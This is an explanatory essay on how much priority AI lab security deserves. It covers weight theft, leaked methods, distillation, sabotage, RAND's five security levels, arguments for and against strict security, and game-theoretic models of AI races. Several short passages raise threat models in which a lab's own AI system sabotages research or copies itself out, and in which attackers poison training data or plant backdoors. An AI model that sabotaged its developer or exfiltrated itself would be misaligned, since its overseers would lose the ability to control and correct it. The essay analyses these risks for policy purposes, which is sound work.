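# How High AI Lab Security Should Rank: The Beliefs Behind the Disagreement

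## What lab security is and what it means to rank it

Lab security is the protection of an AI developer's model weights, research secrets and computer systems against theft and sabotage. It includes measures such as passwords, software updates, guards, background checks on staff and the design of data centres. It matters most for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time. These companies have always had a commercial reason to guard their work. As models grow more capable, there is also a public reason, because a hostile state or criminal group that stole a dangerous model could use it without any of the limits its developer had set.

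People who share that worry disagree about how much effort security deserves. Some would put it ahead of nearly everything else. Others would rather spend the effort on alignment research (work on making AI systems do what their developers intend), regulation or slowing development. A few think better security could do harm.

### What an attacker can take or damage

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model performs well, and the model's abilities are then stored in them. Anyone who can read the whole file can make a copy that works as well as the original. The owner still has the original and may not notice the theft, and cannot get the copy back once it has spread. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American policy research organisation RAND counted at least one case,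 and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

RAND concentrated on the weights because producing them takes huge amounts of computing power, data and good training methods, which are the expensive parts of AI development. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs but still needs computing power for inference, which means running the finished model. RAND estimated in 2024 that inference cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), or under five dollars per million. The thief also needs the architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together, which they might work out from the weights. In practice, they also need serving software, which spreads a model too large for one chip across many and feeds it requests,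 and engineers who can get that software to work. These requirements are a much bigger obstacle for a lone hobbyist than for a government with its own data centres. They also affect how much harm a thief can do, because computing power limits how many copies of the model can run, from a few on a handful of machines to a great many in a data centre.

A thief who holds the weights can also remove the safety training that the developer added before release. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a cross-industry group called the SL5 Task Force, pointed this out in the talk *Security*.

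The size of a frontier model gives defenders an advantage. The weights fill terabytes, so a thief needs time to move them, and a lab can watch for large transfers or cap them. Most employees also never need to read the whole file, so a lab can put the weights behind an interface that lets staff use the model without giving them access to the weights themselves.

Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that let a developer train a better model with the same computing power, lack that protection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), calls them "insights" and includes methods from every stage of the work, from designing a model to making a finished one run faster. It notes that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power a language model needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight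 months. Such a secret can be tiny. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which today's language models rely on, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party, which a cap on outgoing data would not prevent.

Stolen methods also benefit a thief differently from stolen weights. Weights give the thief one working model immediately, without any research, but that model becomes outdated as better ones appear. A method gives the thief nothing to run, but with enough chips, data and able engineers, the thief can apply it to every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique for tuning a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who had obtained it before publication would have had an advantage in each model it trained from then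 on.

Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, lets someone copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. They send the model a large number of questions through the ordinary customer interface, collect the answers and train a second model on them. Developers routinely do this with their own models to get smaller and cheaper ones. RAND's 2024 report lists distillation among 38 routes of attack, but securing the weights does not prevent it. A lab has to monitor and limit its customers' queries, which is awkward for a company that makes its money by selling answers.

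Sabotage, unlike theft, does not require the attacker to take anything. The attacker tries to damage a model, its training data or the machines it runs on, so that the developer loses time or ends up with a model it cannot trust. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists the data that flow into a model among the things a lab must protect, because an attacker could use them to poison the model or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen signal. It also counts the lab's own AI systems as possible insiders that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the lab, though the first draft contains no measures specific to that threat.

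In her 2025 talk, Thiergart argued that the threat of sabotage keeps security relevant even if China catches up with the United States. Two evenly matched rivals would each have more reason to sabotage the other's work, and slow, covert damage could drain a lab's resources before anyone found it. Her argument rests on incentives rather than recorded cases. If it is right, a lab with no secrets left to lose would still need protection.

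Security engineers would classify theft of weights, leaks of methods and distillation as confidentiality problems, and sabotage as an integrity or availability problem. The distinction affects budgets because money spent to prevent one of these losses may do little to prevent another. Thiergart and colleagues, for example, ask for different building standards depending on whether a lab fears only the theft of weights and encryption keys or also sabotage and the loss of its methods. Two people who argue over "security" may therefore want to pay for different protections.

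### RAND's five security levels

The 2024 RAND report introduced the scale that the field commonly uses to measure lab security. Its team interviewed more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They sorted attackers into five classes by the effort behind a single operation and matched each class with a security level (SL).

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Effort behind one operation |
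|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers and people who launch untargeted mass attacks | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists, such as individual hackers for profit, or capable groups on low-priority jobs | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with less money and skill but real access |
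| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 people skilled in hacking, espionage and physical operations, a year, up to $10 million, plus state powers such as the interception of communications |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades |

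The top two levels, SL4 and SL5, are mainly meant to stop state attackers, meaning a government's intelligence or cyber service or a group working for one. They differ largely in how high a priority the attacker gives the operation. According to RAND, the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year but only a handful of SL5-type ones. Whether a lab needs SL5 therefore depends on whether some government ranks that lab among its top targets.

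Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. SL2 requires a lab to keep its weights on servers and off laptops. SL3 requires tight limits on who can access the weights and two independent layers of defence, so that a single failure does not expose them. SL4 requires four layers, along with hardware limits on data flow that an intruder cannot disable with software alone. SL5 requires eight layers and weight storage on a network with no outside connection.

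RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, whereas one at SL5 could plausibly thwart most of the operations in its class. RAND added in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought that the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, and others that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The upper levels therefore rest on informed judgement, and a lab that has implemented every SL4 measure has not proved that it would keep a state out.

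The scale is still in use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the 2024 definitions and add a parallel set of levels for algorithmic secrets, so a lab might aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues published a draft standard for SL5 on behalf of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit. The Task Force wants labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft is mainly meant for a lab that is close to automating AI research. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier labs were around SL2 or SL3, well below SL5.

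### Importance and priority

Almost everyone in this dispute thinks labs need some security. Ranking it means deciding whether the next unit of money, staff or political effort should go to security or to something else. A problem's importance is how bad things would be if nobody solved it. Its priority at the margin is how much good a little more effort would do there, compared with the same effort elsewhere. A very important problem can still be a low priority at the margin, because others are already paying to solve it or because more money would make little difference.

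Two donors can agree on how serious the threat of theft is and still disagree about whether to fund security, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Ana and Ben each have $10 million to give. Both put the chance that a hostile state steals a dangerous model at 40 per cent, and both think the theft would be a disaster. They also agree that $10 million of alignment research would lower the chance of an equally bad accident by two percentage points. Ana believes that spending the money on security instead would close gaps that attackers really use and lower the chance of theft by five points, to 35 per cent. Ben expects a state that is blocked at one gap to try another, so he thinks the same spending would lower the chance by only half a point. Ana therefore gives to security, and Ben gives to alignment.

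Ben could cite RAND, which warns that heavy spending against one kind of attack does not make up for gaps elsewhere. Ana could cite Thiergart, who thinks that labs can make attacks much more expensive even if they cannot rule them out. The size of the sum also matters, because Ben might well rank security first if he had enough money to close every gap at once.

Actual experts divide in a similar way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that some stressed the need for strong protection of algorithmic secrets and others stressed its high cost, but neither group generally denied the other's point. They differed over whether the benefit was worth the disruption for a particular organisation. Even within security, the two yardsticks give different rankings. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted leaders from industry, government and civil society, who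 put a national deterrence strategy first for importance and a shared hub of tools and guidance first for cost-effectiveness.

The ranking can also depend on whether the resource being spent is money, a legislator's time or staff. AI companies pay for basic protection in their own interest, so a donor who pays for more of it may only be saving them money. They have less reason to pay for defences against top-priority state operations, because much of the benefit goes to the public and a company may be unable to justify the expense to its shareholders. Someone could reasonably rank security low as a use of charitable money and high as a use of a legislator's time. Staff are harder to reassign than money, because a good alignment researcher may make a mediocre security engineer.

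### The five cruxes

Ana and Ben agree about how terrible a theft would be, so arguing about that would not settle their disagreement, which comes from different beliefs about whether partial security achieves anything. Such a belief is called a crux, meaning that someone who changed their mind about it would also change their conclusion. *Crux*, an entry by Bensinger, Raemon and gjm on the discussion site LessWrong, gives the example of a person who thinks that it is raining. One of their cruxes might be that they are outdoors and can see and feel the water coming down. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a method called double crux, in which two people who disagree look for a belief that both of their conclusions depend on and discuss that instead.

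A question with as many parts as this one seldom turns on a single belief, and a change of mind may move security up or down a place without taking it to the top or the bottom. Five cruxes account for much of the disagreement:

1. Timelines, or beliefs about when AI systems of a given power will exist, matter because the strongest protections take years to build and may come too late for the models that need them.
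2. The size of the leaders' lead, the time a rival would need to match their best model without theft, matters because a thief gains little from a model that will soon have an equal among open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.
3. The abilities of state attackers matter because defences that stop criminals and let the strongest governments through may fail to prevent the thefts that people fear most.
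4. Whether alignment lacks knowledge or time matters because security can protect the months in which a lab applies methods it already has, but cannot supply ideas that nobody has yet had.
5. The leader's likely conduct matters because a secure lead, one that theft cannot erase, makes the world safer only if the leader spends it on the safety tax (the extra time, money or performance that making a model safe costs) and not on pulling further ahead.

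## The case for putting security first

Writers who rank security at or near the top do so for different reasons. Some fear what a thief could do with a dangerous model. Others worry more that a theft would take away the time the developer needs to be careful. Still others worry more about which government ends up with the technology. These arguments rest on different beliefs, so a reader can reject one and accept another.

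### Safeguards that a thief can switch off

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, argued in a short online post that people underrate the importance of securing model weights, even though they already rate it very highly. He wrote that if the leading lab cannot keep critical models away from actors who would deploy them carelessly, "approximately nothing else matters".

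His argument turns on where a model's safeguards sit. Some run on the developer's own servers, and others are part of the model itself. Stein-Perlman sorted the main techniques by whether they would outlast a theft. With the reasons filled in, his sorting looks like this:

| Safeguard | What it does | After a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment-time measures | Filter dangerous requests and answers, or ban abusive customers | The thief leaves them out |
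| Control techniques | Watch and restrict a model that might work against its developer | The thief would have to rebuild them |
| Harmlessness training | Teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests | The thief can train the refusals away |
| Unlearning | Removes dangerous knowledge from the model | May last, unless the thief teaches the knowledge again |
| Alignment | Gives the model the aims its developer intended | Probably lasts, because the thief has little reason to undo it |

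Alignment holds up best after a theft because a thief also wants a model that does not pursue aims of its own. But if alignment means that a model follows the instructions of whoever runs it, a stolen model will follow the thief's. A terrorist group could then use a perfectly aligned model for an attack. Stein-Perlman concluded that it is much harder to build a critical model that is safe even in a thief's hands than one that its developer can deploy safely.

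The argument holds only if the leader is ahead of open-weight models. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Once they do, securing a closed model with the same abilities protects very little, although the closed model may have other abilities worth protecting. Labs must also have enough time to build defences that work against the likely thief, which may be a government, before the critical model exists. The leader has to deploy its model more carefully than the thief would, but it doesn't have to slow down for safety, which makes the argument much easier to believe.

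### The time to be careful

A developer well ahead of its rivals can stop to test a model and still come first, but a rival that steals the model may pull ahead during the testing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays on the race to build AI systems more capable than people. He thought a lead of one to two years would leave a reasonable margin for getting safety right, while a lead of one to two months would mean a breakneck arms race with no margin.

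Aschenbrenner most feared the theft of a model able to do AI research by itself. A country far behind could run many copies of it to design better models, which would then design even better ones. He expected that any American lead would then vanish and that both countries would skip precautions in the race that followed. Stein-Perlman made a similar point in a later piece for AI Lab Watch, apparently from mid-2025. If thieves can immediately take AI systems that greatly speed up research, he wrote, a developer cannot give safety much priority without losing the race.

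The danger may start before a model can replace a whole research team. *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* argues that a model somewhat better than an entry-level researcher could already speed up AI research considerably, because it would be fast, cheap and better than people at some narrow tasks. Greenblatt thinks risk might rise a good deal if hostile or less careful actors got hold of such a model.

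Aschenbrenner may overstate how much of the lead a theft would erase. In a footnote to his AI Lab Watch piece, Stein-Perlman estimates that AI systems that help a company as much as making its employees ten times faster would speed up overall progress only about threefold, because computing power matters more than labour. A thief with few chips would therefore catch up more slowly than the quality of the stolen model suggests. Aschenbrenner answers that China may be able to build much larger data centres than the United States, so it could still win even if a stolen model only made the two countries equal.

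This argument for security requires more to be true than the one about safeguards. The leading developer must have a lead to protect, and its defences must be able to stop the rivals who could use the model to catch up. Alignment research must be limited by lack of time rather than lack of ideas, and the leader must spend the months of its lead on safety. One commenter on Stein-Perlman's original post doubted the last condition, expecting every company likely to build highly capable systems to scale up about as fast as it could. The commenter still thought theft was bad, but mainly because it added another reckless developer to the existing ones.

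Even that weaker harm can add up. If each developer independently has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk is 10 per cent with one developer and about 41 per cent with five. These numbers are illustrative, and the risks are probably not fully independent when several groups run the same stolen model. If that model has a hidden flaw, the original developer faces it too, so each further copy adds less risk than the calculation implies. The commenter did not think the extra developers changed the odds drastically, but still favoured work on securing weights.

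### A decisive technology in a rival's hands

Aschenbrenner's argument is also about national power. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, to decide military competition between states. If China could steal it, American investment would have paid for China's weapon. Russia, Iran and North Korea might steal it too. He worried about later systems and the methods labs were already developing to build them. He did not think stealing GPT-4 would have helped China much.

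Aschenbrenner considered these algorithmic secrets more important than weights in the short term. He assumed that better methods improve the efficiency of computing power by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, each year. Two years of secrets would then be worth ten times as much computing power, and four years a hundred times. He guessed that American export controls on chips raise the cost of computing power for Chinese labs about threefold, so on his figures one year of leaked methods would cancel their effect.

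Aschenbrenner cites nuclear physics as a precedent. In 1939 and 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to keep their fission research secret from Nazi Germany. Niels Bohr insisted that secrecy must never enter physics, and most physicists rebuffed Szilard at first. According to Aschenbrenner, they changed their minds soon enough to keep important results from the Germans. The precedent is mixed, however, because Soviet spies later obtained the bomb's design from inside the American programme.

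Aschenbrenner also forecast in 2024 that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that has now passed. Without those breakthroughs, he thought, China would get stuck once training larger models on more text stopped working. China did not get stuck, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model that used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to produce longer and longer chains of thought. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, written in early 2025, that OpenAI had demonstrated a similar approach only a few months before R1. He had seen no conclusive evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's model, and R1 still scored below OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks.

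DeepSeek may have worked out R1's method itself once it knew that the approach could succeed, so R1 does not show that Aschenbrenner was right about theft. The episode does count against his expectation that American labs would be years ahead by default if they kept their secrets. If a rival could discover a secret independently within months, stealing it is also worth less to them.

Critics of strict security say that it would slow American labs too much. Aschenbrenner replied that a country is better off working at 90 per cent speed and keeping its lead than losing the whole lead to theft. That is true if security works and slows labs by only 10 per cent, and if everything would leak at once without it. The choice is harder in intermediate cases, where a lab might give up a third of its speed and still lose its most important secrets, since even SL5 doesn't guarantee protection. Aschenbrenner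 himself thought that only a government-backed effort could hold off China.

Someone who thinks alignment is easy, or that no leader would slow down for safety, can still accept this argument. It requires a lead over China and defences that work against China's best operations. Timelines must also be fairly short to justify a crash effort now, and Aschenbrenner was planning for the possibility of human-level AI around 2027. The argument also depends on a political judgement outside the five cruxes, that the world is safer if the United States alone has the technology. A reader who mainly fears that one government or company will use AI to seize power might prefer two rivals that can check each other.

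### Starting early and moving together

Before his 2025 essay, Brundage had put security first for a different reason. In *Why Security Comes First*, written shortly before the second Trump administration took office, he called preventing people from stealing or tampering with AI the highest priority in AI policy, even more urgent than safety, by which he meant the absence of accidents.

Part of his case is that other policies depend on security. A government cannot regulate a technology if nobody can keep it in one place, and it cannot ask people to handle a model carefully if it does not know who has it. A developer cannot make a model controllable while an intruder is poisoning its training data. The argument is strongest for rules meant to bind everyone who runs a model.

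The rest of the case is that security work needs to start earlier, because secure chips, data centres and staff clearances take longer to arrange than the time between model generations. Safety research consists mostly of software and ideas, and AI systems may be able to speed it up. Brundage suggests that a reasonably safe model could help design its successor's training and make that model safer. Nobody can speed up the construction of a data centre in the same way. He would prefer that people work on both problems at once, but if one has to wait, he thinks it should be safety.

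This argument supports starting security work early more strongly than it supports giving security the largest budget. A lab could order secure hardware this year and still spend far more on alignment. In AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman also qualifies the contrast between the two kinds of work. He expects AI to speed up some security work dramatically, and suggests that companies focus for now on the parts it won't help with much.

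*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk published on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that securing weights, unlike alignment, requires no new fundamental science, and calls it one of the most tractable problems in AI safety. If that is right, money may buy more progress there, which is a reason to give security a larger budget as well. But a problem can be very expensive even if it requires no new science, and Aschenbrenner expected weight security to need new hardware and years of trial and error.

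Brundage's argument about timing depends most on when dangerous models will arrive. If they are decades away, there is no hurry, and if they arrive next month, even a crash programme will be too late. The argument also assumes that AI can later take over a good part of alignment research. Someone who thinks that alignment lacks basic ideas, and that the models of the next few years will not produce them, has less reason to let alignment research wait.

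Brundage does not expect companies to solve the problem by themselves, because much of the damage from a theft falls on other people and the public may never hear of it. A company that tightened security alone would also slow its own research and could lose customers to a less careful competitor. He therefore wants companies to tighten security together, under pressure from governments and the public, so that none is at a disadvantage for going first.

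A joint promise would be hard to check because, as Stein-Perlman points out in AI Lab Watch, a company cannot easily prove how secure it is. Each company will therefore suspect the others of cutting corners. When he wrote, the safety policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all allowed them to relax or withhold safeguards if other developers went ahead without such safeguards. He asked companies to say publicly what level of security they would consider appropriate if they had no competitors. That would at least show governments how far competition was lowering security.

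By early 2025 Brundage had narrowed his own goal mainly to protecting weights. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* he suspects that protecting a large share of algorithmic secrets would cost too much because they leak so easily in conversation. He disagrees here with Aschenbrenner, who thought that only dozens of people at a lab really need the key details of a breakthrough. Aschenbrenner's model was the quantitative trading firm, whose staff could give away its advantage in an hour's conversation but mostly do not.

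They also disagree about what labs can ask of their staff. Aschenbrenner wanted extreme vetting and security clearances for research personnel. Brundage thinks clearances for everyone are unworkable, because American labs depend on many researchers who are not citizens, and that harsh measures could destroy the advantage they are supposed to protect. He wants governments and donors to pay for tools that every lab can use, such as hardware that keeps a model encrypted while it runs and open-source software that lets staff work with a model without being able to copy it. The argument about stolen safeguards still mostly holds under this plan, but the plan leaves out much of what Aschenbrenner wanted to protect first.

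### Does nothing else matter?

Stein-Perlman claims that if critical models leak to careless actors, almost nothing else matters. One person who replied found this overstated because careful actors might still compete with the thieves. If careful companies and governments held nine-tenths of the world's computing capacity and the safety tax were low, they might run their own AI systems safely, use them to counter the stolen ones, and expect to keep roughly nine-tenths of the power. Research that lowers the safety tax would then be valuable even after a theft.

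This depends on attack not being much easier than defence. A tenth of the world's computing power could be far more than a group needs to design one deadly virus, and the majority's larger share would not undo the release. The same commenter objected to the words "nothing else", but agreed that people underrate weight security and thought it was plausibly the most important thing to work on at the margin.

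Another commenter found a logical gap, which is that the world may face several problems that are each enough to cause disaster, such as failing to learn how to steer superintelligent systems. Solving one would not remove the others, and each would still matter.

A small calculation shows when this reply works. Suppose that theft has a 40 per cent chance of leading to disaster and misalignment, independently, has a 50 per cent chance. The chance of avoiding both is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 per cent. Cutting the risk from theft by ten percentage points raises that to 35 per cent, and cutting the risk from misalignment by ten points raises it to 36 per cent, so both problems matter. If theft instead has a 95 per cent chance of leading to disaster, the chance of avoiding both is only 2.5 per cent. Cutting the risk from theft by ten points then adds five points, while cutting the risk from misalignment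 by ten adds only half a point. So Stein-Perlman's claim is nearly right only if theft is almost certain to lead to disaster. By the same reasoning, security would hardly matter if misalignment were almost certain to do so.

A third reply was that the main danger comes from whoever first trains a model past some dangerous threshold, since a thief will always be behind. Someone answered that a thief could take the weights as soon as training ends. That answer works if the harm comes from how people use the model over the following months, but not if the model is beyond its developer's control during training or in its first days of use inside the lab, because the disaster may then begin before anyone steals the weights.

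Even so, some security spending would also help protect against the first developer's own model. Aschenbrenner called security the first line of defence against misaligned systems, and wanted labs to build and test superintelligence on computers cut off from outside networks. A barrier that stops a spy from sending out the weights can also make it harder for a model to send out a copy of itself.

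Stein-Perlman's later position is easier to defend than his original sentence. In AI Lab Watch he writes that, compared with perfect security, SL3 or SL4 would add a lot of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster), and that it is much easier to imagine things going well if the weights do not spread immediately. He also says that strong security is not necessary yet, and that for now companies should work towards being able to switch on SL5 quickly when they need it.

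## The case that better security could speed up the race

Most writers who put security first take the race to build advanced AI as given and consider how theft would affect it. A few sceptics accept that a stolen model could cause harm, but suspect that better security would make companies and governments race harder, because the winner could keep what it built. Some add that a government that cannot see into a rival's lab may assume the worst. The sceptics make these points tentatively, and mostly claim that security has a drawback its supporters overlook.

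### A larger prize for the winner

Suppose two hostile states are racing to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people). If the loser can steal the winner's model, the winner won't stay ahead for long, so coming first is worth less and coming second does less harm. Good security makes this theft harder, which gives each state more reason to spend heavily or skip precautions to win.

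Suppose each state values being the only one with AGI at 100, both having it at 50, and the rival alone having it at 0. If the loser of the race has an 80 per cent chance of stealing the model, winning is worth 60 on average and losing is worth 40, a difference of 20. If both states improve their security until that chance falls to 30 per cent, winning is worth 85 and losing 15, a difference of 70. If only one state improves its security, the difference still rises to 45 for both, because the secure state gains more by winning and its rival is less likely to be able to steal the model if it loses.

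Peter Jordan reaches the same conclusion in *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, by imagining two extreme worlds. In one, anybody can steal any model, so nobody can profit from training one. Only a rich group that wanted everyone to have AGI would pay to train one, as philanthropy. In the other, theft is impossible, and the first company or country to build AGI could dominate everyone else, so the incentive to race is enormous. The real world is somewhere in between, and Jordan thinks each step towards the secure extreme makes investment and racing more attractive, because fewer actors can steal the product and compete with its owner.

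Jordan then pointed out that if his argument were right, hardly anyone should invest in AGI while governments can steal from the leading labs. Yet OpenAI had raised $40 billion in its latest funding round, explicitly to build AGI. Jordan could not explain this, and found it just as mysterious that anyone pays to develop open-source models.

One likely explanation is that theft by a foreign intelligence service does little damage to a company's sales. The thief cannot easily sell the model to the company's American customers, and the company will probably replace the stolen model within months. The funding round doesn't refute Jordan, because investors might have paid even more for a lab they thought was secure, but it does suggest that weak security holds back commercial investment very little. His argument is more convincing for governments, which care less about sales and more about whether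 a rival has the same weapon.

The incentive argument also works best if AI improves slowly enough for the loser to steal the model and use it. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay from Astral Codex Ten, suggests that AI may resemble electricity or stealth bombers, where a country that falls behind can "just steal the tech and catch up", unless there is a fast take-off, in which AI goes from slightly above human level to godlike powers almost overnight. In that case, a thief would probably be too late, and the possibility of theft would do little to calm the race.

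Bigger stakes may also make no difference to a state that has already decided to race. Supporters of racing often see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects this view, arguing that racing is not in a country's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race. If the supporters are right, both states will race with or without good security, although security may affect how many precautions they skip. The decision is closer if the paper is right, and a more valuable prize could then lead a state to race.

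Jordan's post leaves out misuse, and he says that anyone who mainly worries about it has a much stronger reason to want better security.

### What a rival cannot see

Another argument for leaving labs partly open comes from a discussion on LessWrong. Trevor Levin (tlevin) proposed that any developer whose model could dramatically speed up research should be transparent about the model and its safety, and should keep it secure. One of the site's developers, habryka, doubted the security requirement, arguing that a country may race harder if it suspects its competitor has a decisive model and cannot steal it to check. Without much confidence, habryka guessed that the best stable outcome would be for the major nations to have access to each other's models.

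Two countries with equally good AI systems could end up racing if each thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the other is well ahead. If being behind would be a disaster, each will invest more as insurance. Each then sees the other investing more, and invests more again. Neither country wants this, and both might stop if they could check each other's AI capabilities, as they might count nuclear weapons.

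*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes something like this in the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviets would have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States rushed to catch up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its own 40, but it kept building and had more than 1,000 by 1965. Emery-Xu and colleagues also note that the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany had clearly lost the war. In both cases, better information would probably have weakened the original motive for racing without ending the race.

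Poor visibility can also make it harder for AI companies to agree to slow down. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a firm's rivals see its internal systems only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm that secretly breaks an agreement build a bigger lead before anyone responds. Security that hides a lab's progress would have a similar effect. Racing in turn encourages secrecy, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out, and that secrecy makes public debate about the risks harder.

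One response is to let rivals inspect a model without letting them take it. A participant in the LessWrong thread suggested giving everyone limited access through an API, the interface customers use. A sceptic replied that a rival could not easily know whether it was testing the lab's best model, or whether the lab had deliberately weakened it. Another participant hoped that OpenMined, which is working on tools for outside access, might help, but the sceptic suspected that a lab would struggle to prove which model it was showing without leaking information. The sceptic agreed that if a lab could prove this, inspection would bring many of the benefits of mutual access.

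Spies may already provide some of this reassurance, as another participant pointed out. They can learn of a breakthrough without copying any weights, so a lab could protect its weights very well and still be fairly visible to a competent intelligence service. This weakens the case against protecting weights in particular. Strict secrecy about research, with vetted staff on isolated sites, would leave a rival more uncertain about the lab's progress.

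tlevin also objected to the comparison with nuclear weapons. A country that counts its rival's warheads doesn't get any warheads by doing so, but one that checks a rival's model by stealing it has the model. Warheads also do little to help build more warheads, whereas a capable model can help design its successor. And a country with several thousand warheads gains almost nothing from more, while a country that stops at a stolen model may fear that its rival will use the same model to move far ahead. The sceptic conceded that it would be very scary if more of the world's resources could go into AI research with the best available system. But if computing power turns out to matter more than weights, stealing a model would not make the thief equal, and the comparison with warheads would fit better.

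Even full access would not end every misunderstanding. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that governments can interpret the same uncertain situation very differently, so one side's reasonable precaution can look like aggression to the other.

### Theft first, lockdown later

Mutual access may not last long enough to calm anyone. A commenter in the thread argued that a government will insist on extreme security at AI labs sooner or later, so the real question is when. In the commenter's scenario, a company with weak security builds a model that speeds up AI research about tenfold. The risk of theft doesn't deter the company because it mainly wants to make money. China steals the model at once, but the American government then secures the lab, and China cannot steal any later models.

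By then China already has a system that greatly speeds up its own research. To stay ahead, the United States races to build AI much smarter than people. The commenter thought that if the lab had been secure before the theft, the United States would have had a larger lead and a better negotiating position, and could probably have waited longer before building such systems. tlevin gave a similar numerical example, in which theft reduces the time available for alignment work and negotiation.

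This scenario is a serious problem for both of the sceptics' arguments. Weak security does not discourage the company from building the model, and mutual access ends as soon as the government understands what the lab has. Late security therefore brings the harms of both theft and secrecy, because the world then has a stronger Chinese competitor that cannot see what the Americans are building next.

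A sceptic could reply that unprepared labs would have to stop work to install extreme security, which would slow the race at a useful moment. The commenter who proposed the scenario considered this but doubted it, particularly if powerful AI arrives soon. A pause is also more useful once AI systems are powerful enough to transform the world, and a pause to install security might come before then.

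The original sceptic's more basic objection was that no lockdown is likely to work. Protecting weights from state attackers would be an unprecedented achievement in computer security. Attackers have a huge advantage against any system that needs internet access or is open to thousands of people, and both will probably be true of a model in commercial use. If so, theft will continue after the government steps in, and neither the benefits nor the harms of strong security will appear.

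### What the formal models find

When a rival steals a model, it learns how strong the leader is and also becomes stronger itself. Two game-theoretic studies help separate these effects by changing what the racers know without changing their abilities.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety level, always wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. With e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, capability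 decides the race and a team gains little by skipping precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues compare a race in which nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, with one in which each team knows only its own and one in which everybody knows everything. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
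|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is the safest case throughout, but a real lab usually has some idea of how good it is. In the first row, where the teams are bitter enemies, knowing about each other makes the race more dangerous because a leader who knows a rival is close cuts precautions to stay in front, which supports secrecy. In the second row, where the teams are less hostile and ability matters less, secrecy is more dangerous because a weak team that doesn't know how capable its rivals are takes risks in the hope of winning, which supports the sceptics.

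Emery-Xu and colleagues drop the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. In their model of two competing states, the state ahead in performance by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m measures how decisive the race is. With d = 0.2, the leading state has a 55 per cent chance of winning if m is 1 and an 88 per cent chance if m is 10. Small advantages matter much more when m is 10, so states have more reason to skip precautions.

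They find that open knowledge is safer than secrecy unless the race is highly decisive. In their main example, secrecy becomes the safer option when m is about 6. They count a world where espionage makes secrets impossible to keep as open knowledge, so their result favours the sceptics for much of the range. They also expect races to be less decisive early on, when nobody knows which ideas will work, and more decisive near the end. On that account, rivals should see each other's progress at first, but secrecy becomes safer as they approach the finish. This fits fairly well with Stein-Perlman's advice that labs prepare to switch on SL5 later.

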